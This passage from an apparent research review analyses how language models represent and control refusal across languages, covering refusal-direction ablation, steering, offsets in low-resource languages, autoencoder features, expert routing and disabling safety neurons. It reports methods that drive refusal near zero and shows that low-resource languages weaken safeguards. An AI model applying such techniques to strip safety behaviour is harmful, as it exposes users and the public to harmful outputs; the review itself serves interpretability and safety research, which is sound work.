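The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The last term sets the component to its average value on harmless prompts instead of zero. The full method then adds *αr*, where *r* is the difference in means, so *α* = 0 gives the average harmless level and *α* = 1 gives the average harmful level.

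The choice of reference point matters more when a study compares languages. The table below adds a third language with a harmless baseline of −3 and shows how far three versions of ablation move the average harmless prompt.

| Reference point | English (baseline 1) | Second language (baseline 0) | Third language (baseline −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (ordinary ablation) | −1 | 0 | +3 |
| English harmless average | 0 | +1 | +4 |
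| Each language's own harmless average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary ablation disturbs harmless prompts by a different amount in each language, so a transfer experiment would mix this disturbance with the effect on refusal. Using each language's own baseline avoids the problem and requires only harmless prompts, which are easy to obtain even in languages where the model seldom refuses.

If harmful prompts in some language also have negative components, ordinary ablation raises those components to zero, which moves the prompts towards refusal. This might be why removing the Bashkir direction more than doubled refusals in Bashkir. Repeating that ablation with the Bashkir harmless average as the reference point would test this explanation.

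Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models, using English prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca. It helped most clearly in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that produced nonsense under ordinary ablation but stayed coherent under the corrected version. In Llama 3 8B, the method also controlled refusal more consistently than activation addition did.

If refusal depended only on the component along *r*, setting that component to a fixed value would produce the same refusal rate for harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3 8B, the two rates nearly coincided at *α* = −0.5 and *α* = 1.5, but not at 0 and 1. Something else about the prompt still influenced refusal, so a single affine function is an approximation even in English. Marshall and colleagues suggest that the direction may be flawed or the erasure incomplete, though a more thorough erasure method did not help in preliminary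 tests.

### Low scores in low-resource languages

The most direct evidence for offsets comes from a 23-language study by Aziz and colleagues. They used each language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, to class ten languages as high-resource, seven as medium-resource and six as low-resource (Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba). Averaged over three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9 per cent in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource languages and 43.9 per cent in low-resource languages.

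They then pooled activations from the ten high-resource languages and extracted a single difference in means. They call it a harmfulness direction, but it also controls refusal. Removing it at a middle layer cut refusal in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen and Gemma, this worked better than removing the English direction, which may be partly because the pooled direction averages ten times as many activations.

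The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages and well above chance in all of them, including several in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts.

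The AUC does not change if every score in a language shifts by the same amount, so it cannot detect an offset, but comparing the scores directly can. In all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower average scores than those in high-resource languages. When the researchers added the direction to Qwen's activations, refusal rose in both groups of languages, but reaching peak refusal took a larger addition in low-resource languages.

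The worked example shows this pattern, but we can't tell from it how much of the change is an offset and how much is a smaller gap. A pure downward offset should make the model refuse fewer harmless prompts as well as fewer harmful ones. Instead, the model refused about 10 per cent of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, compared with about 1 per cent in high-resource ones. This is only weak evidence against an offset, because the low-resource average without Yoruba is 6.5 per cent, roughly what the judge's own errors would produce. But the refusal rates on harmless prompts don't support an offset either.

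### Correcting the threshold with a few examples

If the direction is right and only the threshold is wrong, a few examples should be enough to correct the threshold, since it is a single number rather than thousands like the direction. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language often improved classification along the pooled direction.

They also steered the models with a classifier, adding the pooled direction for prompts it labelled harmful and removing the direction for prompts it labelled harmless. They trained one version only on high-resource languages and another that also included 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The table below shows selectivity in percentage points for the six low-resource languages.

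| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Harmful prompts refused, low-resource | Selectivity, no steering | Selectivity, high-resource training only | Selectivity, with 32 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

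With 32 examples per class, average refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not fall. In Gemma and Qwen, however, most of the gain came without any examples from the target language. Adding them raised selectivity by about 4 points in each model, compared with 22.5 in Llama.

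Aziz and colleagues also used these examples to train the classifier, which could have changed how it weighed different directions, so the gain can't be attributed to a threshold correction alone. Freezing the classifier and changing only its threshold during steering would isolate the effect of the offset.

### Is the separation weak or the score too low?

Wang and colleagues instead attribute weak refusal outside English to insufficient separation between harmful and harmless prompts, and call for training that increases it. Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), in *The Hidden Space of Safety*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing models before and after safety training. They gave the models toxic and non-toxic sentences and measured how much of the variation in the activations lay between the two classes. In Llama-2, safety training raised this share from 0.8 to 61 per cent in English, but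 by only 27 percentage points in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese.

Two classes can be well separated along one direction even when only a small share of the total variance lies between them. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts are 5 units apart on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The AUC is above 0.999, and 86 per cent of the variance lies between the classes. If we add an unrelated axis on which prompts in both classes vary with a standard deviation of 5, that share falls to 19 per cent, but the AUC along the original axis is unchanged. Silhouette scores can also be low when the classes are well separated along one axis.

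Verma and Bharadwaj also measured the last layer, where *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that languages have separated again. They used toxic sentences rather than requests, and none of their three non-English languages is low-resource. Their results are therefore weak evidence about why models fail to refuse in Amharic or Yoruba.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* provides more relevant support for the weak-separation view. It reports that harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in low-resource languages than in English, and that this difference strongly correlates with how often attacks succeed. But the second language in the worked example also has a smaller gap, 3 instead of 5, and its AUC is still 1, so low scores and reduced separation can be two descriptions of the same change.

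A stronger challenge to Aziz and colleagues concerns their harmless prompts, which are everyday instructions that differ from the harmful prompts in style as well as content. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages. With AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. They then used XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. (They describe both groups as safe at one point, apparently by mistake.)

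The AUC fell by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages and 0.276 in low-resource ones. The AUC was 0.993 in French, 0.791 in Telugu, 0.786 in Swahili and 0.561 in Amharic. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar pattern. An offset cannot change the AUC within a language, so it cannot explain these drops.

Translation errors could explain the fall, since a single mistranslated word can remove the difference between two XSTest prompts. Balani and Panda used a fairly small translation model, but languages with similar back-translation scores gave very different results. Their measure of language resources still predicted the fall after they controlled for those scores, but not significantly once they also controlled for how many tokens each language needs per word.

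Balani and Panda show that a classifier trained on English fails in low-resource languages. They conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in those languages, which goes slightly further than their evidence. They trained no classifier on Amharic or Telugu activations, so harm could still be linearly separable in those languages along another direction. The result still weakens the claim that the shared direction captures harm in these languages, rather than the style of English safety tests.

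*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports even less favourable results. In Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, the difference in means usually kept less than 10 per cent of the English signal at layer 16, and in several cases it pointed slightly the opposite way. An offset cannot explain this either, because it cancels out of a difference in means. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which kept 27 per cent. There, raw activations had a negative component along the English direction, even though the difference between harmful and harmless prompts pointed the same way as in English. The raw components alone would have suggested that the direction did not transfer.

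Aziz and colleagues found clear separation in Amharic and Swahili in the same model families, so the difference probably comes from the prompts, the layer or both. Measuring the AUC along their pooled direction with XSTest prompts, and with native speakers checking the translations, would help to identify the cause. On current evidence, the refusal gap is not explained by a complete absence of information about harm, but it is uncertain how much the models represent beyond style.

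### Failures that an offset does not explain

If low scores alone caused the failures, adding enough of the direction would make the model refuse. Aziz and colleagues divided the remaining failures into prompts that their classifier wrongly labelled harmless and prompts that the model answered even after they had added the direction. The table below shows each group as a share of all harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages.

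| Model | Wrongly labelled harmless and not refused | Not refused after adding the direction | Share of failures that remained after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.6% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 26.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 25.3% | 67.8% |

The offset account fits Gemma well, since Gemma refused nearly every harmful prompt that received the addition. The account does not fit Qwen well. In Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6 per cent of harmful prompts as harmful, but Qwen still did not refuse 52.1 per cent of all harmful prompts after the addition.

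The additions may have been too small for some prompts. Aziz and colleagues used the same strength in every language for a given model, although their results show that low-resource languages need a higher one. Qwen may also be unable to write a clear refusal in Amharic, where it scores 26.2 per cent on a four-option test, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The study's judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, so an addition that did move the model towards refusal could look like a failure.

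Poor language ability is a less convincing explanation for the results on IndoSafety, the collection of prompts in Indonesian and related languages. Adding the direction to every harmful prompt raised refusal from 6 to 71.5 per cent in Qwen, from 14.9 to 92.7 per cent in Gemma and from 16.2 to 62.4 per cent in Llama. Some IndoSafety prompts do not call for a refusal, but all three models received the same prompts, and Qwen and Llama again refused far fewer than Gemma.

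For Llama, the classifier also transfers unevenly between languages. Training it only on high-resource languages worsened Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. Aziz and colleagues also added examples from one low-resource language to the training data, then tested the classifier on that language and on other low-resource languages. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. For Gemma, F1 was 0.912 on the added language and 0.908 on the others. For Llama, the scores were 0.804 and 0.628.

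Low-resource languages in Gemma therefore seem to need about the same correction, while in Llama the correction depends on the language. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which studies the same three models, also reports that the connection between safety and language identity varies by architecture. An offset along one axis also cannot explain why, in Ivanova's results, Bashkir and Tajik align best with English at layers other than the one where the English direction was most effective.

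### Ten dimensions instead of one

Aziz and colleagues extracted a difference-in-means direction from each of the ten high-resource languages, and the classifier that guided the steering used the ten-dimensional subspace these directions span. It gave each prompt ten scores rather than one and compared a weighted sum of them with a threshold.

Extra dimensions can correct for offsets without any examples from the target language. In the worked example, suppose harmful prompts in the third language score 0 and harmless ones −3. No single threshold works for all three languages, because harmless English prompts score 1, which is higher than harmful prompts in the third language. Suppose a second coordinate encodes only the language, with a value of 0 for English and 1 for the third language. Adding 4 times this coordinate to the score leaves English at 1 for harmless prompts and 6 for harmful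 ones, and moves the third language to 1 and 4, so a threshold of 3 works for both.

Adding dimensions improved the classifier modestly. Averaged over models and numbers of examples, F1 in the low-resource languages was 0.776 with one dimension, 0.800 with five and 0.810 with ten. F1 rose for all three models, most of all for Llama (from 0.680 to 0.720). One dimension therefore provides most of the information the classifier uses, at least on PolyRefuse prompts.

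The extra dimensions did not always help on other collections of prompts. The single pooled direction, with a threshold set from one harmful and one harmless example, worked best for Qwen and Gemma. The ten-dimensional classifier worked better for Llama. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) was 0.765 against 0.653 on MultiJail, and 0.713 against 0.560 on IndoSafety. This fits the other signs that positions vary more between languages in Llama.

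Aziz and colleagues attribute the subspace's advantage to geometry related to harmfulness because the subspace outperformed a random direction with the same examples, but that control had only one dimension, while the classifier had ten. A fairer control would add nine dimensions to the pooled direction, either random ones or ones that distinguish languages but not harm. If the language dimensions performed as well as the subspace, the subspace would be correcting offsets rather than detecting several kinds of harm.

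The ten dimensions affect only when the intervention is applied. The intervention adds or removes the single pooled direction, so the results do not show that refusal depends on ten directions.

### Nonlinear plots and nonlinear computation

An offset is still compatible with a simple account in which refusal depends on a weighted sum and a threshold. Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal is nonlinear and multidimensional. They ran English prompts from AdvBench and Alpaca through six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2 and Bloom families, with up to about 3 billion parameters, and reduced the activations at each layer to a few dimensions for plotting.

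They compared PCA, which is linear, with two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep each point near its original neighbours. To measure how well harmful and harmless prompts separated in the plots, they used the generalised discrimination value (GDV):

GDV = (average distance within classes − average distance between classes) / √*D*

where *D* is the number of dimensions, after rescaling each one to a common spread. A GDV of 0 means that the classes overlap completely, and −1 means very strong separation.

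The best GDV for each model was between −0.40 and −0.51 with PCA, between −0.60 and −0.73 with t-SNE, and between −0.65 and −0.89 with UMAP. Qwen2-1.5B had the largest difference, at −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP. Hildebrandt and colleagues take the better separation in the nonlinear plots as evidence that refusal itself is nonlinear.

Harmful and harmless prompts can be linearly separable even when a UMAP plot separates them more clearly than a PCA plot does. PCA keeps the axes of greatest variation, which need not be the ones that separate the two classes. Suppose the classes are 1 unit apart on one axis and both spread over 20 units on two others. A two-dimensional PCA plot would show the two wide axes, where the classes overlap completely, although a linear classifier using the narrow axis would separate them perfectly. UMAP could still show two compact clusters if each prompt's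 nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

UMAP and t-SNE also tend to turn loose groups into tight ones, which lowers the GDV regardless of what the model computes. The clusters the researchers found within the harmful prompts could simply reflect the prompts' topics. A fair test would have compared linear and nonlinear classifiers on the full activations, using new prompts. Llorente-Saguer's directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in four other small models, which suggests that a nonlinear classifier would have had little room to improve.

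The plots also show how the models represent two sets of prompts, not whether they refuse them. Hildebrandt and colleagues did not report refusal rates or change any activations, so even if the boundary is curved, the curvature could be irrelevant to refusal. Later work has still treated their result as established. For example, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) cites it as a demonstration that refusal activations form a complex manifold (a curved surface) rather than a simple linear boundary.

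Nonlinear computation is different from a nonlinear plot, and would be needed if the score's relation to harm reversed between languages. Suppose harmful prompts score 2 and harmless ones 0 in English, but the scores are swapped in another language. To refuse only the harmful prompts in both, the model would have to use the score differently depending on the language, which no weighted sum of the score and a language coordinate can do. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports negative values, which suggest that such reversals may occur in the activations, but a linear rule could still work if there were also a separate local direction for harm.

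Refusal cannot depend entirely on reversals of this kind in the languages where the English direction transfers. If it did, removing that direction would have opposite effects in different languages. Nonlinear effects could still make a small difference. For instance, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions can change the effect of the other in later layers.

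*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) compares a nonlinear intervention on refusal with one-dimensional linear ones in two models. A stronger effect from the nonlinear intervention would not by itself show that the model computes refusal nonlinearly, because a more flexible intervention has more ways to change a model's behaviour.

### Comparing linear, affine and nonlinear accounts

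A decisive test would train classifiers of increasing flexibility on some languages and test them on others. The table below lists five candidates.

| Classifier | How it decides | What it needs from a new language |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction and threshold | Compares one score with a fixed threshold | Nothing |
| Shared direction with offsets | Subtracts the language's harmless average first | Harmless prompts |
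| Shared direction with offsets and scaling | Also divides by the gap between harmful and harmless prompts | A few harmful and harmless prompts |
| Shared subspace | Compares a weighted sum of several scores with a fixed threshold | Nothing |
| Nonlinear | Uses a small neural network on the same scores as the shared subspace | Nothing |

In the worked example, subtracting the harmless averages puts harmful prompts at 5 in English and at 3 in the other two languages, so a fixed threshold of 2.5 works in all three. If this fixed-threshold classifier did as well as the more flexible ones in real models, offsets would be enough to explain the differences between languages. If only the nonlinear classifier worked, the simpler accounts would be incomplete.

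Several choices affect whether the comparison is fair:

- Researchers should measure accuracy at a threshold chosen on the training languages, because the AUC within a language is the same with and without an offset.
- They should hold out whole languages, along with close relatives, since a flexible classifier could otherwise memorise where each language sits.
- The harmless prompts should include some that resemble harmful ones, as in XSTest, so that style alone is not enough.
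- The classifiers should predict whether the model refuses as well as whether a prompt is harmful.

A classifier shows only what information the activations contain, so the next step is to intervene. Adding a fixed amount of the direction, as Aziz and colleagues did, cannot distinguish a language that starts at a lower score from one with a higher threshold, because both need a larger addition. Setting the component to a chosen value can. A researcher would set it to the same series of values in every language, for harmful and harmless prompts, and plot the refusal rate against the value. The main accounts predict different curves:

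| Account | Expected refusal curves |
|---|---|
| Languages differ only in their scores | The same curve in every language |
| Languages also differ in their thresholds | Similar curves that rise at different values |
| Refusal also needs a component that some languages lack | Curves that level off at a lower refusal rate in those languages |
| The direction has a different effect depending on the rest of the activation | Curves that differ in shape or direction between groups of prompts |

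In the worked example, setting the component to 5 would cause refusal in all three languages. In Qwen, the failures that remained after the addition suggest a curve that levels off early, but the additions may have been too small. Replies that are garbled or in the wrong language need their own category, because a model that cannot write a refusal would also produce a low plateau.

To test a nonlinear account, a researcher would also need to find pairs of activations that the best affine classifier scores equally but the nonlinear classifier labels differently, then replace the relevant part of one activation with that of the other. If this changes whether the model refuses, the model uses the nonlinear information. If it changes only the classifier's label, the nonlinear structure is present in the activations but does not affect refusal.

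The number of languages limits what this comparison can show, because prompts from the same language are not independent tests of transfer. The 23-language collection has only six low-resource languages, and the results for Yoruba differ sharply from those for the other five. A small advantage for one classifier could therefore come from a single language, so researchers should report results for each held-out language as well as the average.

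## Testing for parts of refusal that are specific to a language

Even if the same mechanism determines whether a model refuses in every language, the model still has to write each refusal in a particular language. Some of the components it uses to refuse a Hindi prompt will therefore differ from those it uses for an English one. Finding such components is not by itself evidence against a shared refusal direction. A test needs to distinguish components that affect whether the model refuses from those that affect only the wording of its reply.

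Researchers have looked for language-specific refusal components among attention heads, neurons, sparse autoencoder features and the experts in mixture-of-experts models. A component that seems specific to refusal in one language may control refusal in that language, but it may instead help the model write the language or be an artifact of the method used to find it.

### Recognising harm and writing a refusal in Sarvam-30B

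Sarvam-30B is an open model for English and the main Indian languages, and it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan computed two directions in each of six languages. They computed one for harmfulness from their matched prompts, and one for the change that accompanies a refusal from replies in which the model refused and replies in which it answered.

The harmfulness directions were most alike in the middle of the network. At layer 11 of 18, their cosine similarity was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and Indian languages. A prompt's language was also hardest to identify from the activations there. A classifier was 99.6 per cent accurate at layer 1 and 96 per cent at layer 18, but 40 per cent at layer 11. Guessing would give 17 per cent. The English direction had a length of 37, compared with 22 to 25 for the others, so harm produced a stronger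 signal in English.

The change that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. The cosine between them was at most 0.10 in absolute value at any layer, although the values for individual languages at layer 11 ranged from 0.04 in English to 0.15 in Tamil. The change was also concentrated late in the network, with its length growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

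This result fits the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found in English, but it is not evidence that refusal differs between languages, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular within English too. Testing for a difference would require comparing the refusal-writing change in English with the same change in Hindi, and Kompella and Mahajan do not report that comparison. If the cosine between those two changes were also about 0.9, the model would use the same two stages for English and Hindi.

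Their interventions suggest that the decision to refuse depends on the shared signal. When they added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 throughout generation, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful Indian-language prompts it had previously answered and 4 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13 per cent of the harmful prompts. In a separate comparison of layers, the effect fell from 93 per cent at layer 8 to 47 per cent at layer 12 and 29 per cent at layer 14. Adding the late refusal-writing direction changed at most one reply in five, so that direction may be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

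### Experts that differ between languages

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. In Sarvam-30B, the router selects six of 128 experts per token in every layer except the first.

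For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. They compared the lists using the Jaccard overlap, the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

At layer 11, the average overlap between English and the Indian languages was 0.43, which is the overlap between two lists of ten experts that share six (6 shared out of 14 different experts). By layer 18, the last layer, the average had fallen to 0.03, and no Indian language shared more than two experts with English. This was no higher than chance, since two random lists of ten would share 100/128 = 0.78 experts on average, an overlap of about 0.04. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same rise and fall.

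Kompella and Mahajan suggest that this late divergence may explain why models refuse less reliably in some languages. But ordinary text follows a similar pattern. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared how four models routed translations of the same general passages. Routing generally differed most from English in the first and last layers and least in the middle. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. An expert that the router uses only for Hindi can't correlate with harm, or any other topic, in English, so lists of experts related to cookery or football might also diverge in the last layers.

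Kompella and Mahajan included one check of this kind. Experts related to the category of harm still had an overlap of 0.117 at layer 18, almost three times the chance level, so late routing does not completely separate the languages. Repeating the analysis with pairs of harmless topics would show how much of the fall to 0.03 is specific to harm.

Unreliable lists would also produce an overlap at chance level. With 200 prompts per language, chance correlations are typically about 0.07 in size, and the ten largest of 128 would exceed about 0.12. If the real correlations at layer 18 are no larger than that, the lists are mostly noise. A split-half check on the English prompts would reveal this. If the two English lists also had an overlap near 0.04, the low overlap with Hindi would have nothing to do with language.

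The lists also concern whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model refused it. This matters in Sarvam-30B because 90 to 95 per cent of the characters in its written reasoning are in basic Latin script, even when the prompt is in an Indian language. The model may therefore be writing English and using English experts while it decides whether to refuse.

The strongest objection is that nobody disabled the language-specific experts. Kompella and Mahajan did change larger components. When they halved the output of the last attention layer, the model refused 54 per cent of the harmful prompts it had answered and one of 35 harmless prompts, but they did not show that this layer works differently in different languages. They measured damage to fluency on English Wikipedia text, so they would have missed damage to the model's Hindi.

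In three models, Bandarkar and colleagues made the routers favour the middle-layer experts used for English maths problems. Average accuracy in ten other languages rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points. To test refusal in the same way, a researcher could make the router favour the English harm-related experts at layer 18 while the model responds to Hindi prompts. If the model refused more often in fluent Hindi, the choice of experts would be a cause of the refusal gap. If it began writing in English, those experts would mainly handle language. The intervention risks damaging the model, since accuracy fell when Bandarkar and colleagues changed routing outside the middle layers.

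### Features that encode a language

Some sparse autoencoder features encode a language and have no particular connection to refusal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were active mainly in one of fifteen languages. Most were in the middle and late layers. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on most other languages. Strengthening them could switch the model's output into that language.

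A feature like this would be just as active when the model gave a recipe in Hindi as when it refused in Hindi, but it could easily be mistaken for part of a language-specific refusal mechanism. It would be active in Hindi refusals and inactive in English ones, and suppressing it could stop the model from producing a recognisable Hindi refusal.

A small experiment posted on an online forum raised a different possibility, that the same feature marks refusal in English and something else in another language. The experimenter translated 200 prompts into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish and tested which features of Gemma-2-2B predicted refusal. One feature predicted refusal in English (coefficient 0.98) but non-refusal in Japanese (−0.79). Most of the other English refusal features no longer predicted refusal outside English.

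Less interesting explanations are possible. The English result for that feature had a *p*-value of 0.014, and with about 16,000 features, up to about 220 could reach that level by chance. Features chosen for a strong result in English will also tend to look weaker in any new data, including new English prompts. The labels came from the first 30 tokens of each reply, and a commenter pointed out that Japanese refusals may open with polite phrases, so those tokens could end before the refusal began. The experimenter did not change any features, so the result does not show that the features control refusal in either language.

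### Safety features and the language of the reply

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar tested whether changing safety-related features also changes a reply's language. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Their prompts came from TechHazardQA, a collection of potentially harmful questions about technology.

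For each language and layer, they selected five "harm" features that best predicted a harmful reply, five "harmless" features that best predicted a safe one, and five features that best predicted the prompt's language. Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream when active. To measure how closely the safety features resembled the language features, they took each safety feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the five language features and averaged the results.

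In the late layers, the average for harm features was 0.34 in Qwen and 0.30 in Llama, but only about 0.1 in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this entanglement and conclude that it depends on a model's architecture.

The differences in entanglement between the three models may come from their autoencoders instead. The autoencoders for Llama and Qwen were trained for the study and have about 33,000 and 115,000 features per layer. Those for Gemma were published ones of a different design, with about 16,000 features, which Google had trained on the model before its chat training. The models rank in the same order by entanglement as by number of features. A larger set of features is more likely to include several with similar directions, which would raise the highest cosine similarity. Training autoencoders of the same size and design on the same text for all three models would settle this.

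The training text, which was largely English, could also explain why English safety features overlapped least with those of other languages. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English-heavy training produces finer-grained English features. Harmful English prompts might then activate specialised features, while harmful prompts in other languages activate the same few general ones. This would make English look isolated even if the model represented harm identically in all eight languages.

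Upadhyaya and Sikdar's interventions give better evidence about causes. In each model, they set the five Hindi harm features to zero at one layer during the first 100 tokens of each reply.

| Model | Similarity of harm and language features | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | Highly fluent replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
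| Gemma-2-9B | 0.04 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

The model also wrote much less Hindi after the intervention in Llama and Qwen, but not in Gemma, as the similarity scores had predicted.

The fall in harmful replies is harder to interpret, because the automatic judges were instructed to count incoherent or repetitive text as safe. In Llama, 24 per cent of replies were less than highly fluent, which could account for all of the 19-percentage-point fall. In Qwen, damaged text could explain at most 21 points of the 31-point fall, so the features probably affect whether the model gives harmful answers in Hindi.

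A German experiment is more convincing. Strengthening the harmless features at layer 18 of Llama reduced harmful replies from 28.3 to 16.2 per cent. The share of lines in German fell by only 6 points, 92 per cent of replies were highly fluent, and none were incoherent. These features seem to make Llama safer in German without disrupting the language. But Upadhyaya and Sikdar did not test the effect of strengthening the same features in English or Hindi, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to German.

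They also swapped features between languages. While a model responded to Vietnamese prompts, they removed its Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced its Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, harmful replies fell from 19.6 to 15.6 per cent, but the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In one example, the model refused a Vietnamese request in Chinese. The swap seems to have changed the language first, and the model may then have refused as it normally does in Chinese.

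A control experiment supports part of this explanation. When the safety features were nearly perpendicular to the language features, the share of Vietnamese lines changed by only about 1 percentage point, and the rate of harmful replies fell by 2.4 points instead of 4. If each rate comes from about 1,500 prompts, a rough 95 per cent interval for the 2.4-point fall is −0.3 to 5.2 points, so the remaining safety effect could be zero.

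The swap also combines two changes whose effects are hard to separate. If harmless features cause safe replies, removing them should have made harmful replies more common, but harmful replies became less common in all three models. Either removing the Vietnamese harm features had a larger, opposite effect, or any large disturbance at that layer reduces harmful replies.

### Attention heads chosen for each language

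Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also differ in importance between languages. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) gave four models ordinary tasks, such as naming antonyms and capital cities, in twelve languages and identified the heads that contributed most to correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most important heads were in layers 12 to 20 for high- and medium-resource languages and in layers 28 to 31 for low-resource languages. The researchers then edited the output weights of each language's heads to make harmful replies less likely.

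Editing these heads reduced harmful replies and barely changed scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness. But the method for choosing the heads had nothing to do with refusal, so the edits may work just because the model uses these heads for almost everything it does in that language.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried a common set of heads, which ranked highly in at least three quarters of the languages, allowing a comparison between local and shared components. The figures below are the shares of unsafe replies on XSafety, a multilingual collection of harmful prompts, averaged over the twelve languages.

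| Model | No edit | Heads chosen for each language | Common heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 5.3% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

Choosing heads separately for each language helped slightly in Llama and not at all in Qwen. But the common heads did not work everywhere. In Phi-3.5, unsafe replies to the researchers' own set of prompts increased in five languages, rising from 5 to 16 per cent in Thai. To show that a head matters only for safety in Bengali, the researchers would have needed to edit the Bengali heads and measure the effect in Spanish.

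### Disabling shared neurons

Two studies come closer to measuring how much of refusal is shared. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified safety neurons in the attention layers for each language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did the same in the feed-forward layers and traced connections between neurons in neighbouring layers, called pathways. Both studies disabled all of a language's safety components, and then only those it shared with English. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to the share of harmful replies.

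| Study and model | AdvBench, all components | AdvBench, shared only | MultiJail, all components | MultiJail, shared only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 6.4 | 36.0 | 5.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 25.9 | 9.5 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| Miao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9 | 21.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Miao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 50.2 | 59.1 | 33.5 | 35.2 |

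Disabling the same number of random components changed the rates by less than 3 points in every case. The judge counted only replies that fulfilled the harmful request, so garbled text can't explain the increases. These experiments therefore test what causes refusal better than the autoencoder experiments do.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, disabling the shared neurons produced between a sixth and just over a third of the effect of disabling the full set. The comparison is inexact because the averages for the full set include English and those for the shared neurons do not. Zhang and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable and conclude that other languages rely on a shared English core, but their figures do not support this. Miao and colleagues found that shared pathways account for more than half of the effect in Llama and all of it in Qwen.

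The two studies might disagree because attention layers are more language-specific than feed-forward layers, or because the studies selected components differently. Subtracting one column from the other doesn't give the language-specific share, since disabling part of the pathways in Qwen3-8B had a larger effect than disabling all of them. Neither study reports the direct test, which would disable only the components that a language does not share with English. This test would show whether Korean-only neurons are enough to sustain refusal in Korean, or necessary for it.

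### Prompts that mix two languages

*Minionese*, the multilingual benchmark of Ifebi and colleagues, includes code-switched prompts, in which the harmful part is in another language and the rest is in English. A model will probably reply to these prompts in English, so they help to separate problems with recognising harm in another language from problems with writing a refusal in that language.

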